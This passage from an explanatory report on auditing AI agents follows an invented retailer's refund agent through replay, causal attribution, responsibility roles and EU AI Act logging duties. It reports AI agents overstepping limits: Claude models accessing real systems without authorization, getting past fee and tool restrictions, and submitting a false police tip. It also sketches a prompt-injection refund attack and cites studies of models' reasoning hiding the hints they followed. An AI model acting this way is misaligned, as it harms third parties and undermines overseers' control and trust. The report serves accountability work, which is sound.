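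The provider may also have replaced the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name `deepseek-chat` stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Of the nine providers studied, five document how to request a fixed version, but none lets outsiders verify which model answered. A fixed seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, doesn't help reproduce a decision if the model has changed.

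Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, although Amazon's cloud still listed it until 10 September. After a retirement, the retailer can still play back old runs but may be unable to do a controlled replay. A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights.

### Deterministic inference

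Engineers can remove the batching effect by making the hardware add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also made the software slower. A separate test that took 26 seconds with the usual software took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

Early versions also slowed down users who didn't need repeatable answers. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), eleven requests shared a server and only one required a repeatable answer, but it cut the speed of the whole group by 56%. *LLM-42* therefore proposes a method that slows only the requests that need repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep most or all of the usual software and hold the shape of the batches constant, which CoRun does by padding them.

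Producing repeatable output has since become much faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs. The researchers tested two open-weight models on their own hardware, and the guarantee holds only while the software version, hardware and settings stay the same.

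A retailer that runs its own model can now get repeatable answers without much delay, while one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer this. Neither can reproduce a run if the order database has changed since the original run.

### How small differences add up

Mismatches build up over a run just as errors do. If each model call independently reproduces its original output with probability 0.98, a 10-call run matches the original in full about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a 50-call run about 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

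The 0.98 is an assumption, but it is close to one measured value. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the load on the server. The final answer changed on 33 of them, or 2.5%, which would make *p* 0.975. At that rate, a 50-call run would match about 28% of the time.

The wording varies far more than the answers do. In the Feynman test, the most common text appeared only 78 times in 1,000. An auditor who required the refund agent's sentences to match would reject nearly every replay, so comparing tool calls and decisions makes more sense.

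In practice, an agent's decisions also differ in how stable they are. The agent will look up order 7731 almost every time, but its judgment of whether a blurry photograph shows a crack may change from one run to the next. One borderline decision like that can cause most of the mismatches, so the auditor should examine it.

### The same decision by a different route

Khatchadourian tested how often agents repeat themselves, using two invented financial jobs with 50 cases each. In one, the agent investigated suspicious transactions and chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. In the other, it dealt with faulty data. The study covers 2,957 runs across 12 combinations of model and task, and counts a case as repeated only if every trial agreed. These are some of the results:

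| Model and task | Trials per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3.3, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With faulty data, Sonnet usually reached the same decision but seldom by the same steps. In three cases, GPT-OSS used an identical sequence of tools but reached different decisions. Such scores can mislead. Granite, a text-only baseline, scored perfectly because it never called a tool, so its sequence was empty every time.

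In one case, involving a negative share price, Sonnet decided to quarantine the record in all three trials but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be three identical refunds, only one of which went through the fraud check. An auditor who compared only the payments would miss two breaches of the retailer's rules.

The number of trials also affects the result. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent trials all agree 73% of the time, but eight trials all agree only 43% of the time. The hosted models had three trials and the local ones eight, so the table overstates how consistent the hosted models are relative to the local ones.

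Khatchadourian acknowledges gaps in the study's records. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's output, it filled in a default, and the records don't show when this happened. The default for faulty data was "quarantine", so the model may not have made all three of the matching decisions about the share price. The logs for the Anthropic models record a temperature of zero, but the software never sent that setting. The retailer should save each request exactly as the harness sent it, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended to send.

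Khatchadourian published the first version in January 2026 and has since revised it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of trading agents, still quotes the older figures of more than 4,700 runs and 50% to 96% repeatability for the leading models. The revision drops a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent, so its smaller set of runs is safer to cite. Both versions test models from 2025 or earlier on invented cases, and neither measures how often a retailer's agent would repeat a refund decision.

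Repeating a decision also doesn't show whether it was right. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), notes that an agent can repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

### Changing one step

Comparing runs shows that something differed, but not what caused a bad outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts with a support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. The payment call moves the money, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision to refund.

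Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step as it was, changes that step, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The investigator can make five kinds of change:

- ask the model to decide the step again
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's response
- edit the conversation so far
- switch to another model from that point on

Suppose an investigator asks the model to decide each step again, 20 times per step, and gets these invented results:

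| Step decided again | Wrongful refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 10 |
| Decide to refund | 11 |
| Call the payment tool | 20 |
| Write the confirmation | 20 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because restarting the agent from the lookup makes it decide on the refund again. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Eleven refunds in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, well below the certainty of the original run. Twenty in 20 is compatible with 100%. The agent therefore committed at the refund decision, and the investigator should look at what the agent had read just before it.

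Some failures happen only when two agents both make a mistake. Suppose a wrongful refund requires the refund agent to misread the photograph and the fraud agent to miss the same problem, and each agent independently repeats its mistake with probability *q* = 0.3 when rerun. Rerunning both agents lowers the chance of a wrongful refund from 1 to *q*² = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Rerunning either one alone lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two separate effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total effect.

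Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the others. Here each step gets (1 − *q*²)/2 = 0.455. In a simulated failure with the same total effect, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two contributing steps and about zero for a step that did not contribute.

These tests used small artificial systems in which Shah had planted the cause. They show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the cause of a real company's failures. The method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so the retailer would need a simulated payment service. The result also describes only the model used in the test, so if the provider has changed the model since December, the investigator learns about the new model.

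Even so, rerunning the agent gives better evidence than asking another model to read the log. According to Ren and colleagues, the best method on one benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

### What a written reason proves

The mirror claim's log might include the sentence "Refunding because the photograph shows a crack." The log can prove that the model wrote this, but not that the crack caused the refund. The customer may also have written that a supervisor had already approved the refund, and the model may have acted on that without mentioning it.

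To test whether a model accurately reports its reasoning, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason mentioned the hints they followed less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their stated reasons for using a tool can also be plausible justifications produced after the fact.

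*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) located the gap between models' reasoning and their actions by having them play poker. The models wrote down their chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule they were applying and their decision. Their action matched the written decision about 99% of the time, but the decision didn't always follow from the rule. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stated a rule under which it should raise, then called because its hand seemed weak. It misapplied its own rule in about a third of the errors Wang could classify, nearly always by acting too cautiously. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced such cases from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

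The refund log could similarly show the correct $50 limit above a decision that contradicts it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for a worse pattern, in which a model identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

Ren and colleagues show what a record looks like when it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. In their invented example, a trading agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock, stores the belief that the outlook is positive, and buys 1,000 shares four days later. The record of that order contains:

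- the headline, its source and its time of arrival
- the stored belief that the agent retrieved
- the model version, prompt and settings
- the agent's reason and its stated confidence of 90%
- the intended order, the check against its limit and the human approval
- the broker's confirmation
- the result of replaying the decision

Only the reason and the stated confidence come solely from the agent. A reviewer who read only the reason, "Upgrade signals upside," would find nothing wrong. The reviewer finds the fraud by comparing the headline with the original news feed, which never carried it. The broker's confirmation also shows that the agent got only 800 of the 1,000 shares it ordered. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision in this way.

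### Why investigators should still read the reasoning

The hint experiments may understate how faithful models' reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a hint that did not influence it, so checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint is a poor test. Faithfulness also varies by task and model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models.

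An incomplete explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. Wang could separate bad estimates from misapplied rules, which need different repairs, only because the models had written down both their estimates and how they applied the rules. If the refund agent writes "this customer has standing approval", the investigator should search its memory for a note recording that approval.

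The investigator can then test the explanation by deleting the note in a controlled replay. If the refunds stop, the note probably influenced the decision. If they continue, the agent's stated reason was wrong or at least not necessary for the decision.

It helps to have the model put its decision in a labeled field. When Wang used a program to pick decisions out of ordinary prose, the actions appeared to contradict them 22% to 26% of the time. With an explicit label, the figure fell below 2%.

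### What to keep for a refund

If exact repetition is impossible, the retailer has to decide which differences matter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) treats two results *y* and *y*′ as equivalent if π(*y*) = π(*y*′), where π picks out the properties that later steps depend on. For a refund, these could be the order, the amount, the card that receives the money, the approval and the fraud check. Two emails that differ only in wording are then equivalent, but refunds of $180 and $108 are not.

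The sample log entry for the mirror refund already identifies the model and tool versions, the rules, the approval and the grant, and the payment processor's log confirms the payment. For a replay or a later review, the retailer should also keep at least:

- the complete input to every model call, including any shortened version of the conversation that the harness created
- the settings that the harness actually sent
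- the harness code and its configuration
- every model and tool response in order, including the payment call that timed out
- copies of the order, the photograph, the fraud agent's answer and the ledger total as they stood at the time
- the agent's stated reason, labeled as its own account

Hashes can't replace the copies because, as Khatchadourian notes, a hash can show that something changed, but explaining the change requires the content. Passwords and similar secrets are an exception. *Chronicle* (2026), a replay tool for testing agents, removes sensitive values before saving anything and preserves the structure its tests rely on.

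With these materials, staff can play back the claim at any time. They should run any controlled replay soon after a complaint arrives, while the provider still offers the same model. After the provider withdraws it, a person can still use the photograph, the fraud agent's answer, the ledger total and the rules to judge whether the customer should have received $180.

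## Naming who answers for the agent's actions

Suppose a review in January finds that the photograph of the broken mirror on order 7731 came from an old online listing, so the customer should not have received $180. The finance director asks who is responsible, which could mean any of five things.

| Relation to the refund | In the mirror claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The customer sent a false photograph, the fraud agent cleared it, and the refund agent requested the payment | Run record, other firms' logs, controlled replay |
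| Authorizing it | The head of customer service allowed refunds of this size with approval, and supervisor 27 approved this one | Authorization record, grant |
| Supervising it | Supervisor 27 reviewed the request, and the duty manager could have stopped the agent | Approvals in the run record, staff rota |
| Being answerable (having to explain it and put it right) | Head of customer service | Authorization record |
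| Being legally liable (having to bear the loss or a penalty) | Possibly the customer, the fraud company or the retailer | Contracts and law, applied to all of these records |

The head of customer service may have been on vacation on 4 December, and still has to explain the refund.

Nian and colleagues use "accountability" in a more technical sense. An auditor must be able to determine whether the agent followed policy and assign responsibility for any violation. They argue that this is impossible without an auditable record. In their framework, the responsible party can be a component, such as the fraud agent. Engineers then know what to repair, but the retailer can't recover $180 from software.

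### Why a log cannot settle liability

Two retailers with identical logs of the mirror claim could recover different amounts, depending on their contracts with the fraud company. If the contract makes the company repay any refund it wrongly clears, the retailer can recover $180. If it caps the company's liability at its fee for the check, the retailer can recover only that fee, say 40 cents.

A court might also ask whether the retailer took reasonable care, which could depend on whether similar shops search for customers' photographs online. The retailer's own log can't show what other shops do, even if the law requires the retailer to keep one. The log is still essential evidence, because without it the first retailer might be unable to prove that the fraud agent cleared the photograph.

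### Six roles to fill before the agent starts work

The retailer can't choose who a court will hold liable, but it can decide who does what. The World Economic Forum's profile covers most of the roles the retailer needs, some under other names.

| Role | What this person does | At the retailer | Place in the Forum's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the outcome | Explains results and puts them right | Head of customer service | Section A, as deployment owner |
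| Granter of authority | Decides what the agent may do | Head of customer service | Section C |
| Accepter of risk | Agrees to the losses the retailer expects within those limits | Finance director | Risk owner's approval, section G |
| Supervisor | Reviews single requests and refuses bad ones | A named supervisor on each shift | Section C, as approver |
| Approver of changes | Decides whether a new release or prompt goes live | Engineering manager | Sections F and G |
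| Incident contact | Receives reports, stops the agent, tells the people affected | Duty manager | Section F |

Whoever accepts a risk should sign off on a numerical estimate of it. In the tests of release 3.2, the agent refunded the wrong order in 5 of 500 simulated complaints. If real complaints resemble the simulated ones, the agent will make about 100 wrong refunds for every 10,000 complaints. If a finance director signs after seeing this figure, others can later examine that decision. It would be much harder to hold the director accountable for a signature under "residual risk: low".

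At the retailer, the head of customer service owns the agent and also grants its authority. This saves time, but it means the person who decides how much the agent may pay alone also benefits when it handles more claims alone. The finance director's signature is the only check on that decision.

The record should give the job title, the name of the person who held it, and the dates they held it. An investigator can then identify that person without searching old staff lists, and can find the current holder of the job if that person has left. Because the refund agent runs overnight, the supervisor and the incident contact also need deputies.

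### Inside one company and between companies

The Forum's profile divides work among the people of one organization. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, mostly divides work among organizations. Developers build the logging, and deployers adapt it and set up the alerts. Its companion report on agents also assigns responsibility to cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can make an agent reliable, secure and trustworthy.

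The retailer needs both the profile and the Consensus. The profile identifies the employee who watches the alerts, but may not list whom to call at the harness developer when the logger drops failed calls. The Consensus makes the retailer responsible for the alerts, but doesn't specify which employee has to watch them. Bengio and colleagues caution that the ten principles in the companion report vary in maturity. Some already have compatible tools, while researchers are still studying practices for multi-agent systems and agentic supply chains.

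### When the parts belong to different firms

The refund agent combines a model from one company, a harness from another, a payment tool from a third and a workflow the retailer designed. Suppose the fraud agent did notice the old listing and sent a warning, but version 8.1 of the harness automatically shortened the conversation and removed the warning before the model decided on the refund.

The fraud company's log shows that it sent the warning. The model provider's copy of the request shows that the warning never reached the model, and the payment company's log shows a valid grant. The harness developer can point out that its documentation describes the shortening and that the retailer left it on. Someone has to compare all four records to find the fault, and the retailer can do that only if its contracts entitle it to see them.

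A small retailer may not get such terms. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to rest with whoever is best able to do so. In the mirror claim, that might be the harness developer for the lost warning and the retailer for the refund limits. If the harness is free open-source software, there may be no company behind it, and its license probably disclaims liability. The retailer then has to fill the developer's role itself or pay someone to do it.

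Large companies have the same trouble with shared set-ups. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner. A written record of which company must cut the connection, and who confirms that it is cut, would have been a simple precaution.

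### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that typically runs from user to agent to skill to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval in between. They propose two measures of how much of this chain a record preserves. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions whose full chain is in the record. Attribution chain depth is the average length, across all actions, of the chain an auditor can recover.

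Three actions in the wrongful mirror refund were poorly logged. The order database recorded only that the fraud agent had read the order, and the payment log recorded only the refund agent's call.

| Action | Full chain | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the claim to the fraud agent | Customer → refund agent → fraud agent (3) | All 3 |
| Look up order 7731 for the check | Customer → refund agent → fraud agent → order database (4) | Fraud agent → order database (2) |
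| Pay $180 | Customer → refund agent → fraud agent → supervisor → payment tool (5) | Refund agent → payment tool (2) |

One chain in three is complete, so completeness is about 0.33. Depth is (3 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 2.3, compared with 4 if the records were complete. With only the payment log, the retailer would see that an agent paid a customer but would see no sign of the fraud agent or the supervisor.

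Depth is hard to interpret without knowing how long the chains should be. A shop with no fraud check and no supervisor has only three participants in each payment, so a low depth may reflect a simple system rather than a bad record. Nian and colleagues therefore treat depth as a diagnostic and leave it out of their test for whether a run is auditable, which does include completeness.

The last chain in the table is also a simplification. The fraud agent answered the refund agent, and it was the refund agent that then sent requests to the supervisor and the payment tool. Nian and colleagues say that when several participants produce an outcome together, the auditor has to recover a network of interactions instead of a single line. They consider the problem of tracing who caused an outcome across several agents largely unsolved.

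Even a complete chain needs careful reading. This one begins with the customer, whose message started the run, but the retailer granted the authority to pay. It also gives the supervisor the same weight as the customer who sent the false photograph.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

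A test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, on a police website, had a form asking for information about an unsolved homicide, and Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and reports Anthropic's remark that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

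Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

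The log contained the evidence, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it for ten weeks. Nian and colleagues measure detection latency only up to the point when someone *could* have found the violation, so by their measure the delay may have been close to zero. A company that reports this measure should also report how long its staff took to find the violation.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic alerted them, they found it in the site's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. This independently confirmed Anthropic's account and showed that the tip hadn't misled any detectives. But the published wording of the tip doesn't mention an AI, so the police would have had trouble tracing it to Anthropic on their own.

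Responsibility is less clear, because it depends on how one reads the instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". If a false witness statement counts as destructive, Claude broke a rule. Otherwise, whoever wrote the instructions left a gap. Anthropic's category, a form that Claude submitted "when it should not have", covers both readings. Under either reading, Anthropic is responsible as a company, because it built the model, designed the test and pointed it at live websites.

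Inside the company, an investigator would need to know who wrote and approved the instructions, who allowed a test on live sites, who was responsible for reading the logs, and who decided when to call the police. A rule that Claude may submit only listed forms would have been safer than a list of forbidden actions. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But vague tasks are common in ordinary use, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

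Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't check the other cases as journalists checked this one, by asking the organization that received the form. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved and judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but for the unnamed sites the public has no other source for either claim.

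### What a search of the logs can miss

The police depended on Anthropic to search its logs well, which had been difficult in the earlier security cases. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident from January.

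Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. By 9 September it had found no further case of similar or worse severity. Anthropic found the police tip, which it considers much less severe, 19 days later. An inventory of which runs had internet access would have narrowed the search.

Australian politicians want someone other than the AI company to report safety incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system, but the breach became public only in September. In October, a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason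 Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The committee's final report, delivered in November, made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

An expert inside the company could shorten the time between discovery and notification, which was nine days in the Philadelphia case. The 72 days before discovery would be harder to shorten, since the expert would have to search the same logs. The proposal also covers only leading AI companies. A retailer would still have to rely on its own incident contact, who needs a deadline for telling affected people and a list of contacts at each supplier.

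### Blame without control

Supervisor 27, who approved the mirror refund at 14:20:05, is the only person in its run record, so anyone looking for somebody to blame will find her first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The record supports her defense. Her phone displayed "Refund $180 on order 7731?" and nothing else. Without the photograph or the fraud agent's answer, she had no way to notice the old listing. Even with the photograph, she may not have had time to look if she was handling dozens of other requests that day. The head of customer service chose the wording of that screen, the number of supervisors and the threshold that determines how many requests they get. It would be unfair to hold the supervisor answerable for the refund merely because her name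 is on it.

But the roles should still be filled, and this is a reason to assign them more carefully. If the roles aren't written down, the blame is likely to fall on whoever was nearest anyway. A named owner also has a reason to demand better controls before signing. The Joint Committee's principle that companies should answer for what they could have prevented works for employees too. If the screen had displayed "photograph found in an online listing" and she had still approved the refund, the retailer could reasonably ask her why.

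To apply that principle, the retailer has to record the conditions of her work along with her decisions:

- everything the screen displayed, including any warning
- how long the request was open before she answered
- how many other requests were waiting
- whether she could refuse, and how often managers overruled refusals

Supervisors should also see the terms of the role before they accept it, and be able to ask for changes.

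The same records can be used against her. An approval after four seconds might look careless, and a manager who wants a scapegoat could quote that figure by itself. If 60 requests were waiting, the quick approval looks more like a staffing problem, so the retailer should never store the response time without the length of the queue.

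## Meeting legal duties and privacy limits

So far the retailer has kept records for its own purposes, such as recovering money and treating supervisor 27 fairly. Some organizations are also legally required to keep records, and privacy law limits what they may keep and for how long.

A law binds everyone within its scope. A formal standard is a technical document that companies can choose to follow, unless a law or contract requires it. Voluntary guidance carries less weight than a standard, although a government can tell its own agencies to follow it. The EU AI Act is a law, and its two accompanying standards on AI logging are unfinished. NIST's AI 300-1 is a draft for voluntary use, and the frameworks from Australia and Singapore are guidance.

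### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The Act covers any AI system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. This includes agents, which have no separate category in the Act. The main documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of its connection to a product or because of how it is used.

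The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex I lists the product laws, including those on machinery and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An agent that stops a lift when a door jams could qualify, but one that only schedules the lift's cleaning would not.

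The other route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Refunds are not on the list. The retailer's agent also serves only US customers, so the Act would not normally apply to it.

The same model and harness could still end up in a high-risk system. If the retailer opened a European shop and let an agent decide which customers may pay in installments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which is listed in Annex III. The annex also lists evaluating workers' performance, which could cover an AI system that graded supervisors on their response times. Whether Annex III applies depends on the system's purpose, not on how much authority it has. It covers a read-only agent that ranks job applicants but may not cover an agent that moves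 millions between a company's own accounts.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release. The July amendment kept that duty but simplified the related registration. For an agent, the reasoning should cover every tool it can use. An agent that only removes duplicate applications may be performing a narrow task, but its task is wider if it can also email rejections.

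In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider by changing a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A retailer that adapted a general-purpose agent for recruitment could take on the provider's duties even if it wrote none of the software.

### The amended dates

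The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, as Zhao and colleagues also report. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III date.

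Systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Agents change often, so a provider that relies on this exemption will need dated versions of the model, prompt and tools to show that nothing significant has changed.

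Other duties kept their original dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the transparency obligations generally apply from 2 August 2026. One of these, in Article 50, requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. If the refund agent answered European customers today, this duty would apply even though the agent is not high-risk.

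### What a high-risk agent's records must contain

Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse in Germany and buys an agent that ranks job applicants and emails rejections. The agent profiles people for employment, so it is high-risk.

| Provision | Duty | Who has it | What stays open for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Provider | Whether each tool's permissions need an entry |
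| Article 12 | Build in automatic logging of events | Provider | Which fields to log for a tool call |
| Article 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Provider, through the design | Whether a person must approve each rejection |
| Article 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider | Who keeps a complete record of a run |
| Article 26 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign competent overseers | Deployer | What to record about the overseers' work |

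Annex IV's nine headings cover the system's purpose and version, its design and development, how it works and its limits, its performance measures, risk management, changes over its life, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity, and monitoring after release. The documentation must explain how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems, and include dated and signed test reports and, where relevant, datasheets on the training data. These requirements are closer to the agent description than to a model card. A system prompt or a payment limit could fit under the design heading, but Annex IV mentions neither. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the July amendment simplifies documentation for "small mid-cap" companies too. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation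 for ten years.

Logging under Article 12 has three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and helping deployers watch it in use. The Act requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A log that recorded "rejection sent" but not the version of the résumé the agent read might satisfy the provider's reading of Article 12, but it would not help the applicant much.

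The retention duty covers only the logs each company controls. Logs of the hiring agent's run may be split among a model provider, a harness host and an email service, and no company has to collect them all. The six-month minimum is also short. An applicant rejected on 10 January could find in August that the logs are gone, even though Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override the minimum.

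Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It does not require approval before each action. Being able to reverse an output is useful for a ranking, which someone can correct before anyone acts on it, but much less useful once the agent has emailed the rejection. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The records suggested for supervisor 27, including whether she could refuse and how often managers overruled her, would be good evidence of that.

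### Delegation and later changes

These articles do not specifically address delegated authority. They do not require a log to identify the grant that authorized a tool call, or to preserve the chain of delegation when one agent hands work to another company's agent. One provider could reasonably include both under traceability, but another might not.

It is also unclear when a change to an agent is large enough to require a new conformity assessment. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the hiring agent gains a tool that searches applicants' social media. If the original documentation never mentioned it, the change looks substantial. If the documentation included the phrase "may add data sources", the provider might claim to have planned for the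 change. A specific list of planned tools would make that claim easier to judge.

The amending regulation partly settles who may inspect the records. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise outside deployers, such as the retailer. A dispute over one hiring decision could therefore involve two authorities, each asking a different company for its logs.

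### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Formal standards could fill some of these gaps. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write the technical foundation in ISO/IEC 24970, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, build on it in prEN 18229-1 and connect it to the Act.

A company that follows a European standard gets a "presumption of conformity" only after the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a published standard and lists it if it reflects the law accurately.

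Neither logging standard has got that far. Smith reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed it as under development in July. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated entry from Germany's standards body, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but classes the European adoption as a project. The standard doesn't appear to have been published by early December.

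The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalog entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's review before the Annex III rules start. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI standards can skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments would then go into the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already reported. The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy, which the European Ombudsman took up with the Commission in late November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

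CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2025 voting draft of ISO/IEC 24970, describes a log entry that can contain a time, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself. The triggering events fall into three groups: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Timestamps must be as accurate as the type of event requires, and entries should follow the order of events where feasible. The draft lists handovers between AI systems as a possible source of log data, which suits the refund agent and its fraud checker.

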